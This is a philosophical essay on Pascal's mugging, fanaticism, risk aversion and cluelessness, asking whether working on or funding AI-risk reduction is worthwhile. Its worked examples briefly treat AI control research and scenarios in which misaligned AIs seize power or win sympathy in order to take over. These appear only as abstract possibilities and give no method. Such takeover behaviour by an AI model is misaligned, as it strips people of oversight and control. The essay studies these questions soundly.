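*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* answers Dylan Matthews, a journalist who had heard people at a conference argue that AI safety work was worth doing however small its chance of success. Matthews recognised this as Pascal's mugging. He objected that the argument depends on telling a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of success from a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance, which nobody could do.

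Many experts don't consider the chance of an AI catastrophe tiny. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the median estimate for human extinction or a similarly severe outcome was 5%. But the chance that one person prevents a catastrophe may be minute, since thousands of other people also affect what happens.

Tiny chances like this, however, are common in politics. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* quotes Rob Wiblin, who put the chance that a volunteer swings a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. People argue about whether campaigning is worth the time, but he had never heard anyone dismiss it merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* makes the same point about voting, and adds that people sometimes misapply the term to anything with high stakes. Even Wiblin's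 lower figure is a billion times the probability that Bostrom's Pascal gave to the mugger keeping his promise.

Work on AI risk could fall in Wiblin's range. If 10,000 careers in AI safety together lowered the risk by one percentage point, the average career would lower it by one in a million, and a donation that paid for a thousandth of a career would lower it by one in a billion. These numbers are invented, but both reductions are far larger than 10⁻¹⁶.

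A commenter defended Matthews by saying that, on present evidence, any tiny chance of success looks as reasonable as any other. But someone who is unsure how small the chance is should use the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and the larger values dominate that average. If she is evenly divided between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵⁰, she should act on a chance of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, that amounts to five lives saved in expectation. If she gives even 1% credence to a chance of one in a million, her overall chance is at least one in 100 million.

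The averaging also explains why critics are uneasy. A donor's most hopeful estimate can determine the result almost alone, even if she gives it little credence, and so can her most alarming estimate of backfire. She is in the position of Wiblin's volunteer if she can explain why her project has a one in a million chance of helping, but in that of Bostrom's Pascal if her only defence is that the chance isn't zero.

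### When the prize is infinite

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God, because any chance of an infinitely good afterlife outweighs every finite loss. *In defence of fanaticism*, by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, gives a modern, secular version. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets, which will certainly save one person from malaria, or on research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. Funding the research has a minute chance, perhaps 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, of leading to infinitely many blissful lives, so its expected value is infinite.

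An infinite V removes the difference in expected value between acting on AI risk and doing nothing. Alan Hájek made this objection to Pascal in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003). Suppose someone tosses a coin and tries to believe in God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as trying to believe. So does doing nothing, because they might still come to believe later. Similarly, an attempt that raises the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe from 90% to 90.1% is worth 0.901V, and inaction is worth 0.9V. If V is infinite, both values are infinite and therefore equal.

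Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) describes how options can tie in value even without a gamble. The universe may be infinitely large and already contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many miserable ones. Saving 8 billion people adds only a finite amount of value, which doesn't change the infinite totals. If the value of an action depends on the total, every option is equally good. Doing nothing is then among the best options, but so is deliberately causing a catastrophe, so hardly anyone would use this reasoning to decide what to do.

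Philosophers have proposed several repairs:

- **Comparing probabilities.** When two options could both lead to the infinite prize, choose the one with the higher chance of it. Finite costs then count for nothing, so a donor would have to give up any number of present lives for the slightest net reduction in risk. If infinite misery is possible too, she needs some further way to weigh one infinity against the other.
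- **Giving infinities sizes.** In some number systems, 0.901 of an infinite quantity is more than 0.9 of it. Hájek objected that the prize is then no longer the greatest possible, as Pascal took salvation to be, because one can always add to it. This matters less for the future of humanity, which nobody has to regard as unsurpassable.
- **Comparing worlds place by place.** A world with one extra happy life and no other difference is better, even if both totals are infinite. This restores the ordinary reasons for saving lives, but when infinitely many places differ in both directions, the answer can depend on the order of adding them up.
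- **Counting only what the action changes.** This brings back a finite V, provided that the action has finite effects. Bostrom noted that an action may have some small chance of infinite effects.

None of these repairs specifically favors inaction. They bring back the earlier comparison, in which an attempt is worth making if it lowers the risk by more than the later reduction it prevents. The loss of present lives counts either as before or not at all.

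### The devil's deals

Large finite values also cause trouble. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) begins with a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering swaps that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the man holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

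Each swap looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. A theory of how to value gambles can respond in three ways:

- A *reckless* theory accepts the last ticket. For any sure payoff and any positive probability, however tiny, some finite prize makes the gamble better.
- A *timid* theory rejects some swap along the way. At some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability.
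- A *non-transitive* theory accepts every swap but denies that the last ticket is better than the first. A can then be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Every theory must be timid, reckless or non-transitive. If a theory isn't timid, a big enough prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability. A finite series of these trades leads from a sure payoff to a gamble with any positive probability, however tiny. If betterness is transitive, that gamble is better than the sure payoff, so the theory is reckless. Someone who refuses to work on AI risk because her chance of helping is too small, whatever the stakes, therefore has to be timid or give up transitivity.

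Timidity has odd consequences. The most natural timid view puts an upper limit on value, or on utility, the measure that an agent uses to compare gambles. If wonderful civilisations flourished long ago in remote galaxies, the universe may already be close to that limit, in which case rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty or preventing an AI catastrophe would add almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas find it implausible that the value of our actions should depend so heavily on lives we can't affect.

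A limit on value can also lead a planner to focus on unlikely possibilities. Suppose the citizens of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past but can't rule out a conspiracy that faked them. If the records are true, value is already near its limit and even a benefit to everyone alive adds little, whereas a benefit to a few people adds a lot if the records are fake. A timid planner may therefore prefer helping a few people in the unlikely case that the records are fake to helping everyone in the likely case that they are true.

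Recklessness has its own problems, which the St Petersburg game illustrates. The game gives 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on forever. Each possible payoff adds one unit to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. So the game is better than any payoff it can give, and a player who has just won would always want to give back her winnings and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory either ranks some game above all of its possible payoffs in this way or violates an even more basic principle, that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens. They also show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff.

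In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people can set formal decision theory aside without being irrational when it leads to paradoxes like this one. On his view, a donor may refuse the devil's last ticket without a theory of where to stop. But she still has to decide whether a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe is more like an early ticket or a late one.

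### Accepting the gamble

Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the view that a large enough prize makes a gamble better than a sure good, however small the chance of winning. He thinks we should distrust our discomfort with this view because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million.

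Wilkinson's main arguments don't assume that people should maximise expected value. One is a dilemma for anyone who rejects fanaticism and so holds that, at some tiny probability, no prize is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If they accept that a large enough prize at that probability is better than saving one life for certain, they must reverse their ranking when every outcome is multiplied by 1,000, even though the two options keep the same structure. If they deny it, however small the sure good is, there must be two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that any benefit at the higher one, however trivial, is at least as good as any benefit at the lower one, however vast. He finds both answers more absurd than fanaticism.

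Another argument starts from the premise that what we ought to do now shouldn't depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, because none of our options changes that. Yet people who reject fanaticism end up ranking their options in a way that does depend on such events.

Jeffrey Russell replied that the general principle behind arguments of this kind conflicts with fanaticism. The principle is that when two options differ only in what happens in one place, events elsewhere don't affect which is better. The St Petersburg game shows how a contradiction can arise. Suppose X is the payoff of one game, and a separate coin is tossed. If it lands heads, our galaxy gets 2 and a distant galaxy gets 2X. If it lands tails, the amounts are swapped. Each galaxy then has a half chance of 2 and a half chance of double a St Petersburg payoff, which is equivalent to playing the St Petersburg game once.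 Judged one galaxy at a time, this arrangement is exactly as good as giving each galaxy X. But its total is always 2 + 2X rather than 2X, so it is also strictly better.

This doesn't refute fanaticism, but a fanatic can't rely on the principle for every gamble with unlimited payoffs. A narrower principle that covers only a fixed and certain amount of distant value avoids the contradiction. Wilkinson (2023) argues in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the premises of the Egyptian argument can withstand the objections from Russell and from Zachary Goodsell. The dispute remains open, but a donor with a one-in-a-million chance of helping can largely ignore it. She would reach odds like hers after about 13,800 of the devil's 50,000 swaps and doesn't need to go further.

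### Ignoring very small probabilities

The most direct way to refuse the mugger is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended it recently, arguing that people live only once, and too briefly to expect very rare wins to make up for all the losses. Wilkinson replies that this may be sensible when only one's own life is at stake, but that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people, among whom even rare successes occur.

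Suppose a billion donors can each lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, and that their effects add up. If each donor ignores probabilities below 1 in a billion, she treats her chance of making a difference as zero and does nothing. Had they all donated, they would have lowered the risk by 10⁹ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, for instance from 20% to 10%. With 8 billion lives at stake, their inaction loses 800 million lives in expectation, or 0.8 per donor. If each donation is $20 and a health charity can save a life for $2,000, giving the money to that charity instead would save only a hundredth of a life per donor.

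The advice also changes with how people divide the same money. Ten donors who give through a single fund lower the risk by 1 in a billion, which is no longer below the threshold. The rule also applies to harm, so a billion people could each raise the risk by 1 in 10 billion and consider themselves blameless.

But the rule leads to inaction here only if the donor applies it to her chance of making the difference. She could instead apply it to the probabilities of the outcomes, which are 20% for catastrophe and 80% for survival, both far above the threshold. She then compares an 80% chance of survival with an 80.00000001% chance in the ordinary way and finds that donating is better. The philosopher Petra Kosonen has likewise argued that discounting small probabilities doesn't defeat the case for protecting the far future.

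Applying the rule to outcomes requires some care, because ten happy years could be one outcome with a probability of one half, or a vast number of slightly different outcomes, each with a probability below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem with what they call tail discounting, which ignores only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. For example, if the chance that the future holds 10⁵² lives is below the threshold, a donor leaves those lives out. That lowers V but doesn't cancel her effect on the risk.

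Even this version implies, implausibly, that a gamble with a probability just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than one with a probability just above it of creating a single life. And a threshold low enough to include ordinary political and scientific efforts will also include some gambles that look as bad as the ones it excludes.

### Risk aversion

A person might take small probabilities seriously but give extra weight to the worst outcomes. One example is Pettigrew's donor, who could keep her money or give it to either the Happy Future Fund or the Quiet End Foundation. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives a version of her choice with different numbers and explains how the weighting works.

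He uses a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. His example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The gamble has a higher expected value, 50 species, but it seems rational to choose the certain 49. Buchak's theory weights the best outcome by R(p) instead of its probability p, where R is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. For a risk-averse person, R(p) might be p^1.5, so an even chance of 100 species counts as about 35. If the worst outcome has probability p, its weight for this person is 1 − R(1 − p), which is larger than p.

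Pettigrew gives the long happy future a value of 10¹⁹ and a probability of one in a million, and the long miserable future a value of −10¹⁹ and a probability of one in a billion. When the exponent is 1.5, the weight of the happy future falls to one in a billion and that of the miserable future rises to 1.5 in a billion, so the miserable future counts for more even though it is a thousand times less likely.

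He also assumes that the Happy Future Fund may backfire. A donation raises the chance of the happy future by 3 in 10 billion, but it also raises the chance of the miserable one by 1 in 10 billion, because work meant to secure a long and happy future may make it long without making it happy. Research on AI safety, for instance, might describe dangerous uses of AI in enough detail to help someone carry them out. In expectation, the donation still gains about 2 billion units of value. With the risk-averse weights, however, the happy future adds only about 4.5 million and the miserable one subtracts 1.5 billion, so the donor does better by keeping her money. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation lowers both chances by 2 in 10 billion, which by the same weights is about 3 billion units better than keeping the money.

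Doing nothing ranks second here, as it did without risk aversion, and with these numbers it doesn't rank first for any exponent. The Happy Future Fund beats it for every exponent below about 1.08, and the Quiet End Foundation beats it for practically every exponent above 1. As the donor becomes more cautious, she switches directly from the first charity to the second.

Pettigrew suggests the conclusion might apply even to people who like risk. He imagines a climber who leads seven others on one rope and must choose between a dangerous ascent and a safe descent. Five of the eight would climb on and three would turn back. He thinks she should turn back, because when a choice may seriously harm others, the views of the more cautious among them deserve extra weight. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too.

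One of several replies Pettigrew considers is that Buchak's theory is wrong because it can lead people to choose a pair of options that is certain to turn out worse than another pair. Suppose Sheila has to choose between a safe and a risky reserve twice, and the second gamble succeeds exactly when the first one fails. If she chooses the safe reserve both times, she sees 98 species, but gambling both times would guarantee her 100. Pettigrew answers that if she knows about both choices in advance, the theory lets her plan for them together and take both gambles.

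Another reply is that art, science or the mere existence of moral agents has value beyond happiness. This would make the happy future better without making the miserable one correspondingly worse, and could reverse the ranking of the charities. He grants this but finds it somewhat ad hoc. A third reply is that people in a long happy future might evolve to be less cautious. He responds that they would be the lucky ones, and that the people who would suffer in the miserable future have the stronger claim to be heard.

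The argument for extinction also depends on which charities are available. Suppose another fund could shift a probability of 2 in 10 billion from the long miserable future to the long mediocre one. With the same weights, it would prevent as much misery as the Quiet End Foundation without reducing the chance of the happy future, so it would rank slightly higher. A risk-averse donor wants above all to prevent vast misery. Extinction would do that only by ruling out every good future as well, and keeping her money wouldn't do it at all.

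## When probabilities cannot be pinned down

Every calculation so far has needed a probability that an action will help or backfire, but a donor may have no good way to choose one. Suppose her evidence about a campaign puts the chance of backfire between 0.3 and 0.6 but gives her no reason to prefer 0.4 to 0.5. She could pick a number anyway, but some philosophers and economists think she should base her decision on the whole range.

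They describe her beliefs with a representor, a set containing every probability function that she hasn't ruled out. Each function assigns a precise probability to every relevant claim, so the campaign has a different expected value under each. Suppose again that the campaign lowers the risk by one in a million if it works and raises it by the same amount if it backfires, with 8 billion lives at stake. The campaign then saves 3,200 lives in expectation if the chance of backfire is 0.3 and loses 1,600 if the chance is 0.6.

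A common rule for choosing with a representor is maximality. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every function in the set. A person may choose any option unless another available option is better. By this rule, neither the campaign nor doing nothing is better than the other.

The two options aren't equally good either. If they were, a small bonus for doing nothing would make it the better choice. But if keeping the money also let the donor save ten lives elsewhere, the campaign's advantage would range from −1,610 to 3,190 lives, so neither option would be better under every probability function. Philosophers call such options incomparable.

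### Staying with the status quo

Maximality permits the donor to campaign or not, so a defender of inaction needs a further assumption. Bewley (2002) adds one in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986. Under this assumption, called inertia, a person leaves the status quo only for an option that is better under every probability function, so the donor keeps her money.

Bewley, an economist, wanted to explain why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. If one person thinks an event has a 40% chance and another thinks it has a 60% chance, both should welcome an even bet on it. In his theory, they bet only if the lowest probability one of them allows is above the highest the other allows. Inertia also protects people from exploitation, because someone who moves only to better options can't be led through a series of swaps back to the option she started with.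 Someone who chooses at random between incomparable options might pay a little to swap A for B, then accept C for B and A for C, and end up with A again and less money.

But Bewley says that inertia doesn't follow from rationality, and that choosing an option incomparable with the status quo would be equally rational. He also identifies the status quo with a person's existing plans, so inertia favors doing nothing only for people who weren't already planning to act. A researcher who had planned to spend next year on AI safety would go ahead, while a donor with the same beliefs but no such plans would keep her money.

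The economists James Dow and Sérgio Werlang reached a stronger result for investors in 1992. Suppose an investor judges each option by its worst expected value, and an asset pays 1 if an event with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 happens. If the price is 0.45, buying has a worst expected value of 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15. Selling short, which means receiving 0.45 now and paying out 1 if the event happens, has a worst expected value of 0.45 − 0.6 = −0.15. Doing nothing is worth 0. It is strictly best at every price between 0.3 and 0.6, and the investor buys only below that range and sells short only above it.

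This depends on her having nothing at risk to begin with. Suppose instead that she will lose 1 if the event happens, so the asset works as insurance. Without it, her worst expected value is −0.6. If she buys it for 0.45, she loses 0.45 whatever happens, so she should buy. Bewley says that people who judge by the worst case are very likely to buy insurance, while people who follow his rule may stay uninsured.

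Anyone who thinks AI is dangerous if left alone is in the second investor's position, so worst-case reasoning may favor acting. But a campaign that might itself cause the disaster doesn't offer the protection of insurance, which pays out when things go badly. The campaign's worst expected value may be lower than that of doing nothing.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when we cannot say which of two actions has the better total consequences, even in expectation. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) distinguishes a harmless form of the problem from a serious one.

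The harmless form arises because small acts change who exists. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a different child as a result, and that child's actions will have effects for centuries. Those effects don't fade, and they are unlikely to cancel out in fact, because the sum of many random steps tends to drift away from zero. But you have no more reason to think that helping her will lead to a dictator in the 22nd century than that walking past will. The two possibilities therefore deserve equal probability and cancel in expectation, which leaves the benefit to the old lady as the reason to help.

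The serious form, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Saving a child's life also affects the size of the population, through the child's own descendants and because parents tend to have fewer children when fewer die. There are serious arguments that a larger population would be good and serious arguments that it would be bad. They don't mirror each other as the two stories about the dictator do, so nothing entitles a donor to assume that they cancel. (*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a reply to Greaves, argues that the line between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes.)

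AI policy has the same structure. A campaign for a pause might give researchers time to make AI systems safe, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead, and these two possibilities are not symmetric.

Greaves tentatively models this with a representor, a set of probability functions, and compares three rules for what a person may do. The liberal rule is maximality. A restrictive rule permits an act only if no alternative has a higher expected value under any function, so if different functions favour different acts, no act is permitted, not even doing nothing. Her third rule often leaves it indeterminate whether an act is permitted. It clearly forbids an act if, under each function, some alternative has a higher expected value, even if that alternative differs between functions.

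None of the three singles out inaction, but Greaves observes that many people respond to cluelessness by holding back. Some who are drawn to effective altruism still give little or nothing, and she thinks this is because they want more confidence that a donation would do good. She also takes seriously the reply that a rational person settles on a probability and maximises expected value, in which case her discomfort would have no rational basis.

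### The unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni has extended the worry from bednets to every action, including work on AI safety. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, starts from two limits on what people can foresee. They can describe many possible futures only coarsely, for instance as "misaligned AI takes over", and they have never thought of many others. A restatement followed in June 2026. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, considers what could justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, which means counting the consequences for everyone, everywhere and at any time. He has three premises:

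1. To prefer A to B on these grounds, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to weigh up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value. A rule of thumb that favours A isn't enough by itself.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such reason. Any precise value she assigned would be arbitrary, and so would a best guess about which action is better.
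3. People's understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified, on impartial grounds, in preferring any action to any other.

His main example is AI control, a field that develops ways to stop AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. He divides the future into four cases. Misaligned AIs may permanently impose their values, relatively benevolent humans may do so, relatively malevolent humans may do so, or something else may happen. In one of his estimates, control work lowers the chance of the AI case by 2 percentage points. The benevolent case gains 1 point, the malevolent case 0.1 and everything else 0.9. The AI future is worth 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2 and the rest 0. If the benevolent future is worth 2, the change in expected value is

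0.01 × 2 − 0.02 × 0.7 − 0.001 × 0.2 = +0.0058.

If it is worth only 0.2, the result is −0.0122, because the future that the work prevented was better than most of what replaced it. DiGiovanni gives three such pairs of estimates:

| What differs within the pair | Favourable estimate | Unfavourable estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The benevolent human future is worth 2, or only 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| Control work lowers the chance of the AI case by half a percentage point, or raises it by as much | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
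| The probability taken from the AI case all goes to benevolent humans, or mostly goes to other bad outcomes | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

He admits that he made up the numbers and says this is the point, since no evidence fixes them more narrowly. Under maximality, one unfavourable probability function is enough to stop control work from being better than doing nothing. The dispute is therefore about which functions belong in the representor. DiGiovanni quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who doubt that any reasonable representor contains even one function on which work against AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100.

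The first pair looks easiest to reject, because accepting its unfavourable estimate means allowing that a future run by misaligned AIs might be worth more than three times as much as one run by benevolent humans. DiGiovanni also assumes, for simplicity, that the values of the four cases vary independently. If the AI future usually had a low value when the human future did, the gap between them would vary less, and fewer of his functions would be unfavourable.

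The other two pairs are harder to dismiss because they concern ways the work could backfire. For example, control methods might make AI companies complacent, or affect a race between states that ends in war. Someone who cares only about people alive today can set aside most doubts about the value of distant civilisations, but she still has to judge whether the work makes people alive today safer.

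### Objections to suspending judgment

An obvious objection is that unknown good and bad effects should cancel in expectation, as they did in the example of the old lady. DiGiovanni replies that new discoveries can undermine the assumption of exact symmetry. For example, someone who realises that campaigning for the welfare of digital minds could help a misaligned AI win sympathy and take power ought to revise her view of what else she has missed. Robi Rahman commented that this is good news, since anyone who learns which way her estimates are biased can correct them. DiGiovanni responded that we don't know the direction of the bias, because the evidence points in several directions and nobody knows how to combine it.

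Another objection is that forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, so a best guess about AI policy may also be slightly better than chance, which would be enough to act on. DiGiovanni accepts that forecasting records provide weak evidence for this. But he thinks it unclear how to weigh them against biases in which possibilities people think of, and against past discoveries that reversed earlier views about how to do good.

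It therefore matters where trustworthy guesses end. Nobody suspends judgment about how to treat a headache, though headaches also have consequences that nobody foresees. DiGiovanni argues that we should suspend judgment when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. Jim Buhler, in *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), objects that it is still unclear where this line falls, and thinks there are at least some contrived cases in which a person could be justified in acting on a best guess about the impartial good. The objection is modest, but it means that the third premise has to be argued separately for each kind of action. A narrow technical grant and a campaign that might change relations between great powers may fall on different sides of the line.

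Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that doing nothing is best. Doing nothing also has consequences that nobody can foresee, and DiGiovanni says he isn't favoring it. If impartial comparison gives no answer, a person can still act on other values, such as honesty, compassion or loyalty to the people close to her. These might lead her to leave AI risk alone, or equally to work on it, for instance because she wants her children to be safe.

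### Thornley's coin flip

In August 2026, an EA Forum competition for essays against the argument drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The judges were DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Andreas Mogensen, who have all worked on cluelessness. One of them wrote the argument, so it is perhaps unsurprising that no entry changed their minds significantly, and they withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000 for that reason.

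The first prize went to Elliott Thornley. He imagines a claim X about which you know so little that your representor includes probabilities for it below 1% and above 99%. You have three options:

- save 100 lives if X is true;
- save 100 lives if X is false;
- save 1 life for sure.

If X has a probability of 0.5%, the first bet saves only half a life in expectation, which is less than the one life the sure option saves. The same is true of the second bet if X has a probability of 99.5%. So neither bet is better than the sure option under every probability function, and DiGiovanni's first premise gives you no reason to prefer either bet to it. Yet choosing the sure option seems wrong, because under every function at least one of the bets does much better.

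Thornley then adds a fair coin. You toss it and take the first bet on heads and the second on tails. If p is the probability of X, the expected number of lives saved is

½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50.

The p cancels, so the coin flip saves 50 lives in expectation under every function. That makes it better than saving one life for sure even by DiGiovanni's standard, which contradicts his conclusion that no such preference is ever justified.

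Thornley generalises this by defining two kinds of action. An action is *nowhere-optimal* if no function in the representor gives it the highest expected value of all available actions. Saving one life for sure is an example. An action is *somewhere-uniquely-optimal* if at least one function in the representor gives it alone the highest expected value. Each of the bets is an example.

By a known theorem, every nowhere-optimal action is worse than some random mixture of other actions under every probability function in the representor. The theorem requires, among other things, that if the representor contains two functions, it also contains every weighted average of them. By contrast, no action or mixture can be better than a somewhere-uniquely-optimal action under every function, because that action is the single best under at least one. Thornley concludes that people must not choose nowhere-optimal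 actions and may choose somewhere-uniquely-optimal ones. He suggests that a person can find one of the latter by writing down the probabilities she would give if forced to, and then maximising expected value.

In practice, that makes her choices close to those of someone who maximizes ordinary expected value. But she chooses the action because it is permitted, without believing it is better than the alternatives, and she may use different probabilities for her next decision.

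### Doubts about the reply

Nowhere-optimal actions are harder to identify. Thornley proposed comparing an action with its "flanking variants", the actions just to either side of it. For example, however long you reflected on your present evidence, you would hardly conclude that donating $5 to the Make-A-Wish Foundation does more good than donating $4.99 and also more good than donating $5.01. Thornley inferred that the $5 donation is nowhere-optimal.

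A commenter found a gap in this inference. If a cent makes no difference, the three donations tie, and an action that ties for first place is still optimal. Thornley tried a weaker claim, that an action that is never the sole winner and sometimes loses must be at least weakly worse than some mixture, but found that this was false too. In his example, saving 50 lives for sure is never the sole winner, yet no mixture improves on it. He conceded that the test doesn't rule actions out. We would instead have to ask directly whether reflection could ever put an action in first place, alone or tied, which he admits is much harder to answer.

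Clifton called the argument "really neat" but had other doubts. He thought that being best under a single probability function was very thin support for an action, because the same action may be terrible under another. For example, continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI company might be uniquely best on one view of the evidence, while on another the employee should resign and campaign for a pause. Clifton was reluctant to let such support override other moral views. He also questioned whether anyone could identify the best actions among the vast number available.

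The coin flip also bothered him. Before the toss, you prefer flipping the coin to saving one life for sure. After the toss, you hold one of the two bets, and whichever one it is, you no longer prefer it to saving one life for sure. You therefore have to commit to a plan that you will certainly stop preferring. Thornley answers that his rule never calls for randomising. It uses the mixtures only to identify actions to avoid.

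### Does the coin flip rule out inaction?

Thornley's example has a special feature that affects whether his result counts against doing nothing about AI. The result seems to count against it because saving one life for sure, like inaction, looks like the safe choice that a timid person makes. A different example, which is not in his essay, shows how much this conclusion depends on the special feature.

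Suppose there are two opposed campaigns, one for strict AI rules and one against them. If X is true, the campaign for the rules does 100 units of good and the campaign against them does 100 units of harm. If X is false, these effects are reversed. Each campaign also costs 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. With p as the probability of X, the expected values are:

- campaign for the rules: 100p − 100(1 − p) − 2 = 200p − 102
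- campaign against the rules: 100(1 − p) − 100p − 2 = 98 − 200p

The first is positive only if p is above 0.51, and the second only if p is below 0.49. When p is between these values, inaction alone has the highest expected value. If any function in the representor puts p in this range, inaction is somewhere-uniquely-optimal, and Thornley's rule permits it.

Tossing a fair coin to choose a campaign doesn't help. Its expected value is the average of the two campaigns' expected values, which is −2 under every function, so inaction is better by the strictest standard. Weighting the coin doesn't help either, because at p = 0.5 each campaign is worth −2 and so is any mixture of them.

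The examples differ in what happens when a bet goes wrong. In Thornley's, a wrong bet saves no one but does no harm, so a right bet and a wrong one average out to a gain. In the campaign example, a wrong campaign does as much harm as a right one does good, so the two cancel out on average and only the cost remains. If a right campaign gains 100, a wrong one loses L and each costs 2, the coin flip is worth (100 − L)/2 − 2, which is positive only if L is below 96.

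| Loss from a wrong campaign (L) | Value of the coin flip | Probabilities of X for which inaction alone is best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 | none |
| 50 | 23 | none |
| 100 | −2 | between 0.49 and 0.51 |
| 300 | −102 | between 0.245 and 0.755 |

Whether cluelessness permits inaction on AI therefore depends largely on what happens when attempts to reduce the risk fail. A failed technical project may only waste its budget, but a failed political campaign may discredit its supporters or provoke the race it was meant to prevent.

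The campaign example also bears on the reversal argument. For someone with a precise probability, inaction is best only if her estimate falls inside a narrow range, which looked like a coincidence that needed explaining. If her beliefs run from 0.3 to 0.6, no coincidence is needed, because that interval contains the whole range. Even if she could run the campaigns at any scale, and the cost shrank so fast with scale that inaction was best only at exactly p = 0.5, her interval would still contain that point.

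If her probabilities range from 0.3 to 0.6, all three options are somewhere-uniquely-optimal, so she is allowed to do nothing but may also support either campaign. Asked how to choose among permitted actions, Thornley said that he would first check for moral constraints and then prefer the action that is best on the probabilities he would give if forced to name them. If she would say 0.55 when pressed, the campaign for strict rules is worth 8, so she should support it. If she would say 0.505, she should do nothing.

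She is also no longer permitted to do nothing once she finds an option that is certain to do slightly better. If a quiet research grant gains 1 under every function, inaction is worse than the grant and therefore impermissible under maximality. The risky campaign is still permitted because it beats the grant under some functions. DiGiovanni describes this structure in general terms and accepts its odd consequence that an action known to be better than nothing need not be preferable to one not known to be. But he doubts that anyone can now identify such a grant.

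### Combining interventions

Several interventions together might be better than doing nothing even if none of them is on its own. Michael St Jules, who took part in the forum exchange about extinction, has shown that such a portfolio can be better than doing nothing on every worldview.

In an invented example, a donor can fund technical safety research or support arms-control talks. If the main danger is a misaligned AI, the research does 10 units of good, but the talks do 4 units of harm because they distract governments. If the main danger is a race between states, the talks do 10 units of good, but the research does 4 units of harm because its results make AI systems more useful to the rivals. Each option is therefore worse than doing nothing on one of the two views. If the donor gives half her money to each, and half the money has half the effect, she does ½ × 10 − ½ × 4 = 3 units of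 good on either view.

The arithmetic is the same as for the coin flip, so a portfolio of exact opposites also fails. But a portfolio avoids Clifton's worry about changing one's mind after the toss, because the donor funds both projects and the harm from one offsets part of the benefit of the other. It is therefore a more practical alternative to inaction than randomising. However, it protects her only against dangers she has thought of, and DiGiovanni's argument is mainly about unforeseen ones.

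Effects on other people's plans can also undermine the case for a portfolio. Suppose a fellowship draws an engineer away from a project that is neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Under some probability function in the donor's representor, that project may have been extremely valuable, which would make the fellowship worse than doing nothing under that function. DiGiovanni makes this point about interventions in general. If the donor had a precise probability, the engineer's opportunity cost would be a single number to subtract, but with a representor it can be enough to make an otherwise good fellowship incomparable with inaction.

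### Degrees of preference

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in the competition, objects to maximality because a single function that ranks the options differently, even by a tiny margin, turns a clear preference into no preference at all. He proposes that preferences come in degrees. One of his measures takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values, then divides the difference between the midpoints by half the sum of the ranges' widths.

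The donor's campaign ranged from −1,600 to 3,200 lives, a range with a midpoint of 800 and a half-width of 2,400. Doing nothing has a midpoint and width of zero, so the campaign is preferable to degree 800 ÷ 2,400, or about 0.33. If the campaign's worst case were a loss of only 10 lives, the degree would be about 0.99. A degree above 1 means that the whole range is above zero, which is when maximality also favours the campaign.

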